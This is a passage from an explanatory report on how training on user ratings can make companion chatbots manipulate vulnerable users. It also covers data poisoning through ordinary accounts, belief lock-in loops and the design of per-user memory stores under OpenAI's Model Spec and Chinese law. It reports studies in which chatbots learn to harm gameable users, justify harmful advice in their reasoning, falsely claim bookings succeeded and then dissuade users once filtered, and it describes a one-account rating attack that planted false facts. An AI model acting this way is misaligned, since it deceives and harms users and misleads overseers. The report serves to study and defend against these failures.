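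Larger models can be more or less safe, depending on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in versions of three of these settings, with half the users gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than others. In the therapy setting, this gap shrank as models got larger (a rank correlation of −0.84, where −1 would mean the gap always shrank with size). The gap grew with size when a general-purpose chatbot advised people about trying something harmful for the first time (0.81) and when it discussed politics (0.72).

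To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting one step at a time. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between larger model size and greater harm. The results came close to those for therapy only after they also stated users' vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models apparently respond better to a clear warning, but they are also better at noticing when a user is seeking approval and exploiting it.

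Safety training offered some protection, since two mid-sized models without it had gaps about as large as those of the smallest chat models. But good behaviour before feedback training did not guarantee good behaviour afterwards. One four-billion-parameter model began with no gap and ended with a larger one than the two smaller models in its family.

The damage may also spread to other subjects. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated therapy users, then tested its honesty in unrelated situations. When 5 per cent of the users were biased towards harmful advice, its score on one honesty test fell from about 48 to 44.9 with one training method and 41.4 with another. Results on a deception test were less consistent. With the first method, the deception rate was 27.9 per cent with no biased users, 30.5 per cent when 10 per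 cent of users were biased, and 28.8 per cent when 20 per cent were. The drop in honesty is concerning, but the differences in deception are so small and uneven that they are weak evidence of a general increase.

### Ten conversations in 500

If 2 per cent of users are gameable, a random test of 500 conversations will contain about ten of theirs. Suppose the new version of a chatbot misbehaves in all ten, and a model judge catches 80 per cent of harmful replies but wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. The judge will correctly flag about eight replies and wrongly flag about 25. It would also have wrongly flagged about 25 replies from a previous version that treated everyone well. A rise from 25 flags to 33 could easily be due to chance, so the developer might well release the new version.

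The harm is even harder to detect if it occurs only in conversations about certain subjects. Suppose one in 20 of the gameable users' conversations concerns a temptation that the chatbot has learned to encourage. A random sample of 500 conversations would then have a 61 per cent chance of containing none of these, and the developer would need to sample about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

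Standard benchmarks did not solve this problem. When 2 per cent of therapy users were gameable, Williams and colleagues' chatbot scored no worse than the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Eshuijs and colleagues compared seven safety benchmarks with the harm that appeared after training. Only the sycophancy benchmark usefully predicted that harm, mainly in the advice setting, where the chatbot had to infer what the user wanted to hear.

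A better test would deliberately include many vulnerable users. Five hundred conversations with them would give the developer 500 chances to see the behaviour instead of ten. Testers could also send the same message twice, with notes describing a gullible user and then an independent one, and compare the advice. But they would have to guess which traits matter, and they wouldn't think to test a trait like favourite colour. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting suspicious conversations from the training data, which must contain the relevant clues. Outside auditors can do this only if the company gives them access.

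How often a manipulation tactic appears is also a poor guide to how much it matters. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation in longer conversations, recommends prioritizing rare tactics that sharply weaken a user's resistance as well as common ones. Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal manipulation either. When Williams and colleagues had their therapy chatbot reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

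### Defences against manipulation

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies during training. One was to mix in examples from publicly available safety datasets. The therapy chatbot remained harmful even when these made up 75 per cent of the training data, but its benchmark scores improved, which could give a developer false confidence.

The other was a filter, in which GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed those where the chatbot had behaved harmfully, even if users had liked them. The researchers tried several versions, including one that used a list of principles like a constitution. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had accepted. The filter's instructions specifically named hiding errors as deception, and in the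 booking setting the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The researchers did not try adding a separate safety score to the reward. With enough weight, that score could outweigh a gameable user's six-point preference for open encouragement. But if the chatbot steers the user more subtly, and a safety model scores that reply 8 and honest advice 9, only a very large weight would be enough. A safety reward therefore depends, as a filter does, on recognising manipulation. The safety model should also be given the notes about the user, because advice that is harmless to most people may be dangerous to someone recovering from an addiction.

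Another defence is to warn users during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to an AI agent that was trying to change their beliefs. Without warnings, their beliefs moved towards the agent's goal by an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale. When the interface pointed out manipulative tactics as they occurred, the shift was 3.3 points. This is encouraging because the participants were people rather than simulated users. But the agent had a set goal instead of habits learned from ratings, and a platform can warn users only about tactics it detects.

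The main weakness of the training experiments is that the researchers built in users whose feedback could be gamed. The experiments show what training can do if such users exist, but not how many exist or how often they rate replies. The simulated users also rate every conversation, while most real users give no feedback. Eshuijs and colleagues compared their simulated ratings with a second model's and found little agreement.

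Studies of people provide some support for this. Williams and colleagues cite research by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions. Users of Claude also gave more thumbs-up than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or actions. A developer could reasonably assume that some users are gameable, without treating 2 per cent as an estimate of how many.

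### False ratings from a few accounts

Gameable users are sincere, but other people may rate replies dishonestly to change what a chatbot tells everyone, which researchers call data poisoning. Tay and BlenderBot 3 attracted people who wanted offensive replies, which are easier to recognise than false claims in polite language.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that a single person with an ordinary account could cause lasting changes in a model that many people share, using only prompts, upvotes and downvotes. Many earlier attacks required privileged access to training data or to the system itself. In the experiments, this feedback introduced false facts and fake financial news into the model and made it more likely to write insecure code. These results undermine the assumption that ratings affect only a chatbot's style.

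Small amounts of bad data can matter in other forms of preference training too. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Fu and colleagues, using their benchmark PoisonBench, found that the effect of poisoned preferences grew log-linearly. If this means that each doubling of the poisoned share adds about the same effect, then removing half the bad examples undoes only the last doubling, and a filter that catches most of them could still leave much of the damage. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), larger models often generalise the poisoned behaviour more strongly.

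Hillel and colleagues call for stronger defences against malicious users who stay within a platform's rules. An obvious first step is to limit how much each account can contribute. An account that supplies 500 of 50,000 ratings controls 1 per cent of the data, and a limit of five ratings would reduce that to about 0.01 per cent. The developer also needs a limit for each subject, because if only ten ratings concern a little-known company, five from one account are half of them. These limits work best alongside checks that the accounts are independent, because one person can open many accounts and strict limits block some feedback from honest users who report a lot of problems.

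Provenance records store where each training example came from, including the account, date and model version. They let the developer find everything that a suspicious account contributed and retrain without it, though they do not prevent poisoning. If a release test reveals a fault, the developer can look for its source among 50,000 pieces of feedback by training versions that each leave out one group of accounts. Keeping these records can compromise privacy, especially for people who have confided in an AI companion, so a company should probably replace names with codes and limit how long it keeps the records.

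Outlier checks flag accounts whose ratings differ sharply from everyone else's, or bursts of similar ratings about one subject. Like the method for discounting trolls, they can catch an honest minority, so sending unusual ratings to a reviewer would be safer than deleting them automatically. They can also miss harmful feedback from ordinary accounts, such as the misplaced praise that Liu and colleagues found in chat logs.

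Another approach is to prove a limit on the damage attackers can do. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops guarantees against attackers who can adapt while a model is learning. One of its experiments trained a reward model on human ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. But that reward model was very simple, just a weighted sum of features from a pretrained language model. Proving a useful limit for a large chatbot whose weights all change during training would be much harder.

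Expert review before training is probably the strongest defence against false claims, because reviewers can check a source instead of counting votes. They can't read every rated reply, but they could check those that would change what the chatbot says about health, money, security or a living person. They could also turn the claims in these replies into test questions and compare the model's answers before and after training. An added safety reward would help less, because a safety model that doesn't check facts may give a high score to a calm, polite paragraph of invented financial news.

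### When users' opinions change too

Filters and account limits rest on the assumption that users form their honest judgements independently of the system. But a chatbot can influence its users' opinions, and a company may then train the next version on those opinions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop could reduce the diversity of people's beliefs and leave a population confident in something false.

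In their mathematical model, users and a chatbot try to estimate an unknown quantity, each with their own imperfect measurements. The chatbot also learns from users' beliefs, and users learn from the chatbot's. The users treat its answer as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told it, so they count some evidence twice. If there are *N* − 1 users, the chatbot gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the chatbot's belief a weight of λ₂, then one trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by

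(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the factor is 1.21, and after ten trips the old evidence counts about 6.7 times as much as it should. If both weights are 0.09 instead, the factor is 0.81, and the old evidence fades to about 12 per cent of its original weight after ten trips. When the factor is greater than one, the weight of the old evidence grows exponentially, and new measurements, which arrive at a steady rate, cannot offset it. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has zero probability of settling on the correct value.

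This result is less alarming than it sounds because the proof concerns the exact value and gives no estimate of how far off the group will be. The threshold also depends on how the chatbot combines beliefs. If it averages its users' beliefs instead of adding up their confidence, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the factor is λ₂. The group then gets stuck only if users trust the chatbot more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so the condition does not automatically hold for a chatbot with millions of users.

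They also simulated 100 agents with opinions on four controversial questions from Reddit. The agents repeatedly consulted an authority that based its view on theirs, and GPT-4.1 Nano played both the agents and the authority. Over 200 rounds, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the questions. Some of the agreement may also have come from using one model for every role.

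For evidence about people, the researchers analysed about a year of WildChat conversations and measured how varied users' moral, political and religious concepts were. Over the whole period, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers then checked whether the trend changed suddenly when a new version of either model arrived, reasoning that most outside influences change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three updates they could examine. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users, all six estimates pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant.

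Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know what caused the drops. A new version may have different abilities, which would change what people use it for. A narrower range of concepts in messages also doesn't show that people's beliefs became more alike. The study gives developers a good reason to look for a feedback loop, but it doesn't prove that training on users' reactions caused one.

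The evidence is better for one part of the loop, technology's influence on users. In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran cite a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people in which changing what users saw altered the emotions they expressed. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems will inevitably influence preferences, so developers should govern that influence instead of treating preferences as fixed targets.

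When a user's preferences change, it is unclear which ones should count. A woman who objects to sexist remarks may stop flagging them after a year with a chauvinist companion. She now finds the companion acceptable, though by her old standard it has worn her down. But later preferences can also be the better guide. A smoker may resent a chatbot's reminders to quit, then be grateful for them a year after stopping.

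According to Kanwal and Tran, Carroll and colleagues model this mathematically by letting an AI's actions change a person's preferences. One cautious rule they consider permits only behaviour that is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might hold. Suppose the reminders are worth −2 to the smoker now and +5 to the later non-smoker, while doing nothing is worth 0 to both. The rule would then forbid the reminders. It would also often leave an AI unable to do anything useful.

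Kanwal and Tran want constraints that permit some influence. In their framework, a person's preferences θ and beliefs *b* change along with the state of the world *x*, depending on the AI's action *a* and the design of the interaction *m*:

(*x*, *θ*, *b*) at the next step ~ P( · | *x*, *θ*, *b*, *a*, *m* ).

Separating *a* from *m* makes it possible to ask whether a change came from the model's responses or from a choice by its designers, such as how the app frames a request for feedback. One constraint limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. Another requires that the person, judging by their final preferences, would endorse the whole course of events. The case of the woman who no longer minds sexist remarks might satisfy this second constraint, so the framework relies heavily on its further requirement to limit manipulation. Kanwal and Tran present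 the mathematics as a sketch, and a developer would have to infer people's preferences from behaviour that the chatbot may already have influenced.

A safety reward is poorly suited to this problem because it scores one reply at a time, and a year of individually acceptable replies can still change someone. A filter is also poorly suited because there may be no dishonest or harmful rating to remove. Experts can help by keeping a standard that does not change with the ratings. In Qiu and colleagues' model, relying more on outside evidence would lower the weight the chatbot gives to users. With 100 users and λ₂ at 0.1, reducing λ₁ from 0.2 to 0.05 lowers the factor from 2 to 0.5. This argument applies most directly to factual questions. On moral questions, a fixed standard could preserve the experts' own mistakes, so they would still need to revise it, preferably after consulting people who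 rarely use the chatbot.

Trials with real users could be a much better test than any simulation so far. Qiu and colleagues think companies with their own chatbots are best placed to run randomised trials. A company could keep some consenting users on a version that does not learn from ratings, then compare their opinions with those of other users after a year. Researchers outside the companies could run smaller trials with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

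## Personalised knowledge bases: storing one user's corrections

False ratings and feedback loops do damage because one person's feedback changes a model that many people share. A personalised knowledge base avoids this by keeping each user's corrections separate. Fan and colleagues have a similar store, a database of each user's good and bad interactions. They list it with output filters as a way for platforms to restrain what companions express. So the store could hold a user's own instructions or act as another platform safeguard, and these two purposes can conflict.

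### From a complaint to a stored entry

Suppose a woman is role-playing an office story, and her AI companion, playing a colleague, remarks that her skirt is too short. She replies in brackets, "Out of character: don't comment on my clothes." The system must do several things to honour this request next month.

The system first has to detect that she has made a lasting request. Without the brackets, the same words could be her character talking to a colleague the character dislikes. Role-players' habit of marking messages "out of character" therefore helps the system too. If it is still unsure, it can ask her.

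Next, it has to write an entry. As *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes, a popular memory system called Mem0 prompts a language model to extract short notes from long conversations, then consolidates and stores them. Summarising is risky, though. "The user dislikes talking about fashion" is a plausible summary of her request, but it would stop the companion discussing the costumes in a film and might not stop it remarking on her skirt. It is safer to keep her own words and record where they came from:

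| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Request | "Don't comment on my clothes" |
| Source | Her own message, out of character |
| Date | 3 March |
| Scope | All characters, but only remarks about her |
| Status | Active, confirmed by her |

The source field separates what she asked for from what the system guessed about her. The date helps when a later request contradicts this one. The scope is the hardest field to fill in because she didn't mention other characters, so the system should confirm its guess with her.

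The system then has to retrieve a stored correction when it is relevant. *Memory-assisted prompt editing to improve GPT-3 after deployment* (2022) describes an early design called MemPrompt. GPT-3 answered each question and stated how it had understood the question. Users could correct that statement, and MemPrompt stored the correction and added it to the prompt when a similar question came up. In one example, GPT-3 took a sentence about a man who had "started using again" after his mother's death to be about spending money. A user could reply that it was about drugs. Seeing the interpretation lets users correct the specific misunderstanding instead of guessing why an answer was bad.

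Searching for similar messages works less well for a boundary. If the woman writes "I walk into the party", her message doesn't mention clothes, so the search may miss the entry and the companion may admire her dress. The system could search again with the draft reply before sending it, but this would slow the conversation.

The system could also load every entry every time. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that system prompts extracted from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest that these assistants usually load a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. This avoids the risk of failing to retrieve a relevant entry, but any entry can then intrude on a conversation where it doesn't belong. Suppose a user has 200 entries, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of intruding on a given conversation. About 87 per cent of conversations would then contain at least one intrusion, compared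 with about 5 per cent if the system loaded only five entries. These figures are invented, but each added entry raises the risk, so a store that only grows will become a nuisance. A sensible compromise would be to load a few firm boundaries every time, including the one about clothes, and retrieve everything else when it seems relevant.

The stored entry *m* is added to the text that the model reads, which changes the probability of a reply *y* to the conversation *x* from π(*y* | *x*) to π(*y* | *x*, *m*). The function π stays the same, whereas training on the user's complaint would change it for every user.

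The drawback is that the model has to read and follow the entry each time. One line about clothes may have little effect in a long conversation full of remarks about them, much as earlier insults can keep influencing a companion after its settings change. Training can make the model behave well without a reminder, so it suits corrections that nearly everyone would want.

Finally, the system has to let her change her mind. If she later writes that the companion may comment on her clothes when she asks, the system should narrow the existing entry rather than add a second note, which would leave the model to reconcile two contradictory instructions in every conversation.

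### When the entry meets a character

Three months later, the woman starts a story with a fashion designer. Another user created this character and set him to criticise everyone's outfit. The system retrieves the woman's entry, which conflicts with that setting.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an AI agent appropriately ignores, constrains, updates or uses the memories that it retrieves. Each response could be right for the entry about clothes, depending on what she does next:

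| What she does | Suitable response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for train times | Ignore the entry | The answer doesn't mention her preference |
| Watches the designer's fashion show | Constrain it | He criticises the models' clothes but not hers |
| Says that she now enjoys compliments on her clothes | Update it | The system allows compliments and keeps the ban on criticism |
| Walks into a party | Use it | Nobody remarks on her dress |

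At the fashion show, the designer can stay in character and still respect her request. But if she asks him to fit her for a gown, he can't do both, and a written order of precedence can help decide which instruction to follow.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its version of 27 October 2025, ranks instructions as follows, with the highest authority first:

1. Root: fixed rules that no message can override.
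2. System: further rules that OpenAI sets and can vary between products or groups of users.
3. Developer: instructions from a company that builds an application on OpenAI's models.
4. User: requests from the person using it.
5. Guideline: defaults that users or developers can override, even by implication.

Quoted text, the outputs of tools such as web search and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default.

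If a companion app runs on one of OpenAI's models, the app's maker counts as the developer, and the character's settings would probably reach the model in a developer message. They would then outrank the woman's request, and the designer could criticise her gown. This is awkward because a stranger who wrote a character would have more say than the person talking to it. The app's maker could fix this by stating in its instructions that users' stored boundaries take precedence over character settings.

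The result may differ if she wrote the designer's settings herself and they have only a user's authority. A later instruction overrides a conflicting earlier one at the same level, so her recent settings would replace the entry from March. But the *Model Spec* also tells the model to lean towards treating earlier context as relevant where that is plausible, given how much time has passed. Since both readings are reasonable, the companion should step out of the story, ask her once and store her answer as an exception.

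An entry's authority depends on how it reaches the model, because an instruction normally has the authority of the message that contains it. *PersistBench* treats memories as part of the system prompt. On a literal reading of the *Model Spec*, a user's note in a system message would have OpenAI's own authority and outrank the app developer's instructions. The same note would have no authority by default if a search tool returned it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a clarification that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this matches what the user intends. It would be more reliable to give each entry its author's authority, however the entry reaches the model.

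OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document leaves such details out because it describes the model, whereas memory and custom instructions are features of the product. That boundary may have moved since then. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements, lists a revision of 29 October 2026 that adds guidance on memory and personalisation.

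### When the entry breaks a rule

Suppose the woman has also stored the request "When I mention my sister, tell me I need nobody but you." In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section to the *Model Spec*, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even when a user sees the assistant as a companion.

The *Model Spec* tells the model to collect every instruction that might apply, then discard any that conflict with a higher-ranking instruction, have been replaced by a later one at the same level, or seem to be mistakes. The request about her sister conflicts with a root-level rule, so the model should disregard it but still follow her other entries, including the one about clothes. The model can also be affectionate, as long as it doesn't encourage her to rely on it instead of her sister.

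Repeating the request wouldn't help, because 50 copies would rank the same as one. Approval ratings, by contrast, can outweigh a safety score in training.

Not every rule is so strict. The outcome depends on the level of the rule that a request contradicts:

| Stored request | Rule it contradicts | Outcome under the October 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| "Talk like a realistic pirate" | Avoid swearing (guideline) | The request prevails, although it doesn't mention swearing |
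| "Roast me when I'm late" | A default against abuse that users can override | The request generally prevails |
| "Agree with me even when I get a fact wrong" | Truthfulness (user-level default) | It needs an explicit instruction |
| "Tell me I need nobody but you" | Respect real-world ties (root) | The rule prevails |

The third request is the hardest to settle. OpenAI wants defaults such as truthfulness to change only on explicit instruction, so that they don't "quietly drift". A system that only infers that a user enjoys agreement shouldn't start endorsing her mistakes. But if she has typed the request herself, two parts of the *Model Spec* seem to conflict. Users may explicitly override a user-level default, yet OpenAI also promises that personalisation in its own products will never override anything above a guideline.

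The promise may cover only changes that OpenAI or its software makes on a user's behalf. Her typed request would then count as an instruction rather than personalisation. But a request she typed in March may no longer feel explicit in December, when she has forgotten it and trusts the answers. A good product would remind her that the setting is on, or periodically ask her to renew it.

Platforms can also check requests before storing them. The woman would then learn immediately that the companion won't follow her request about her sister, instead of wondering later why it seems to have forgotten. The system still needs to check each entry again when retrieving it, because the rules may have changed. OpenAI revised its principles for teenagers in December 2025 and again in August 2026, so an entry that was acceptable when a teenager wrote it might not be now.

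An order of precedence specifies what the model should do, but doesn't guarantee that the model does it. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. If a bad entry could cause serious harm, the platform should leave it out of the context if it can, rather than rely on the model to disregard it.

### Memory and sycophancy

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI found no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy, but researchers had few ways to check this. *PersistBench* notes that earlier memory tests, such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval, mainly examined whether a system could summarise past events or answer questions about long conversations. A system can do well on these tests and still bring up memories at the wrong time.

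*PersistBench* examines two kinds of misuse: memories that leak into contexts where they don't belong, and memories that make a model more sycophantic. It attributes the second risk to how memory systems condense a long history of interactions into a user profile and add it to future conversations. *Recalling Too Well* tested three popular memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, and found that such systems may increase sycophancy. It looks for faults that the memory system introduces, rather than a model's general tendency to agree with people.

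Such a fault could arise during extraction, for example. After a quarrel, the woman might write, "Maybe my sister never cared about me." A memory system could store this as "The user's sister doesn't care about her", leaving out both her doubt and the quarrel. When she later asks whether to invite her sister to a wedding, the companion may treat the sister's indifference as fact. Without the memory, it would have had to ask how the sisters were getting along.

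Retraining the companion chatbot to be less agreeable might not solve this, because it would also be relying on a false record. The memory system should preserve uncertainty and dates, and keep opinions separate from instructions. Following an instruction such as "Don't comment on my clothes" isn't sycophantic. But "My sister never cared about me" is a claim that may be wrong, and storing it shouldn't make it more credible.

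Developers can test for the problem by asking the same question with and without the memory. If the tone changes but the factual answer doesn't, the memory is probably harmless. But some facts about a user should change the substance of an answer. For example, a recipe should change if the user has a nut allergy, but not if they believe nut allergies are a myth. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which entries are relevant to each test question.

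*MemSyco-Bench* also counts the proper use of memories as success. A developer who measured only sycophancy might conclude that the best system was one that ignored every memory. Such a system would never become sycophantic because of its memories, but it would also break every boundary its users had set.

These tests can show that memory sometimes causes sycophancy, but not how often this happens to a company's users, whose stored opinions may differ a lot from the test cases. The later research is therefore compatible with OpenAI not finding a broad effect.

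### How far personalisation should go

Knowledge bases can avoid some of the disputes that arise when a developer combines many people's ratings. If 60 people accept a companion's remark and 40 object to it, the 40 can store their objections without changing how the companion treats the other 60. Fan and colleagues argue that general standards can conflict with the norms of particular communities, and cite research by Mirowski and colleagues on comedians, whose work may not fit a rule that an assistant should always be harmless.

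Storing one user's corrections works best when they affect only that user. A user could store a preference for cruel jokes about a colleague and then post the jokes online, and the colleague would have had no say. Limits that protect other people are therefore fairly easy to justify.

Limits that protect users from their own requests are harder to justify. The woman might say that what her companion tells her about her sister is nobody else's business. OpenAI tries to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, partly to avoid being paternalistic about such choices. But months of conversation with the companion may have helped create her wish for isolation, and she may regret it later. This is a reason for some limits, though it could also excuse almost any interference unless rule-makers must show that the danger is serious.

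Someone also has to choose the limits. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the *Model Spec*, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The company argues that training models to obey instructions according to its own view of what is good for society would mean judging morality too broadly. Choosing even a short list of rules that nobody can override requires some of that judgement.

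In China, the government has set many of the limits through its rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. Article 8 forbids verbal abuse that damages users' dignity, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text. It also forbids pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. A stored request to be told "I need nobody but you" could easily fall under the ban on pandering.

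The same article forbids content that violates "socialist core values" or involves illegal religious activities. A companion might therefore refuse to pray with a believer whose church lacks official approval, even in private. Here the limits do suppress a minority's values, and the believer can't avoid them by storing a preference.

Rules written by a company or a consulted majority could have a similar but milder effect. The level of the rule matters a great deal, because a comedian can override a default against abuse by asking for harsh jokes but can't override a fixed rule with the same wording. Platforms can therefore protect minorities by keeping fixed rules few and specific, and by telling users which rule blocked a stored request. If platforms also counted these refusals, experts could see when a rule repeatedly blocked the same kind of harmless request. This would make the knowledge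 base part of the user-to-expert channel that Fan and colleagues propose.

Personalisation can also make companies complacent. If a companion insults women by default, each new user has to hear the insult before she can store an objection. The company could present the memory feature as its solution while leaving users to correct the companion, which is the shift of responsibility that Fan and colleagues feared. When many users store the same correction, the developer should consider changing the default for everyone.

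### Consent and deletion

An entry about clothes reveals little by itself, but 200 entries could reveal someone's illnesses, beliefs and family quarrels. A 2026 commentary from Fudan University warns that companion platforms may exploit such private information commercially. It adds that model developers, platform operators, character creators and users are all involved in storing and processing it. The designer character, for example, needs to know not to mention the woman's clothes, but the stranger who created him doesn't need to see her entry.

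She should also be able to give separate permission for remembering and for training. She may be happy for the companion to remember her illness but refuse to let the company train a shared model on what she said about it. If a single switch covers both, she can keep her words out of training only by turning off memory, and then she has to repeat her corrections in every conversation.

Once the system deletes an entry *m* from the store, the current conversation and any summary that includes it, the chatbot goes back to answering from *x* alone. The system must also not write the entry again the next time it reads the old chat. The source field helps it do this and delete the summaries.

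Removing a conversation's influence from trained weights is much harder. In a simple form of training, each step changes the weights *θ* according to

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ − η∇*L*ₜ(*θ*ₜ),

where *L*ₜ is the loss on the examples used at step *t*, ∇*L*ₜ is its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η sets the size of the step. Suppose the woman's chat was among the examples at step 500. The developer could record the change made at that step and subtract it from the finished model, but this wouldn't produce the model that would have existed without her chat. Every step from 501 onwards started from weights that her chat had already altered, so those later changes would have been different too.

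It is therefore much better to let users withdraw before training starts. For example, a company could wait 30 days before training on new conversations and exclude any that users delete in that time. This would delay improvements slightly and would not help people who changed their minds later.

China's rules treat storage and training differently. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that Article 16 requires providers to protect interaction data with measures such as encryption, and to let users copy and delete it, including their chat history. Unless the law provides otherwise, providers need the user's separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in that data, and explicit consent to share interaction data with third parties.

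The draft of China's rules on human-like AI was stricter than the final version. According to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, it would have required separate consent for training on users' interaction data as well as on sensitive personal information. The final version protects a user who tells an AI companion about an illness, but probably not one who only complains about remarks on her clothes. A thumbs-down rarely contains sensitive information, but the conversation a developer needs to interpret it may.

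Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that the rules give users "full control over their personal data", but the rules' text grants less than that. Article 16 gives chat records as its example of data that users can copy or delete, but doesn't mention notes that a system has inferred from those records or models already trained on them. A user could therefore delete a chat while its influence remained in the model's weights, unless another law gave her a further right.

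Other articles affect how companies handle feedback. Article 11 requires them to guard against data poisoning and check training data regularly. Article 21 requires them to provide a convenient way to complain, publish a deadline for replies and report the outcome. Article 21 would help companion users whose complaints now go unanswered.

The rules cover services that imitate a person's character and offer ongoing emotional interaction to the public in China. They exclude work assistants, customer service and educational tools that don't offer such interaction. Latham & Watkins think the rules are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue warnings and suspend new registrations. In serious cases, or if a provider refuses to comply, they can shut the service down and fine the provider up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). The maximum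 fine rises to 200,000 yuan if a violation harms someone's life or health. A large company could easily afford either fine, so the power to stop its service is the stronger deterrent.
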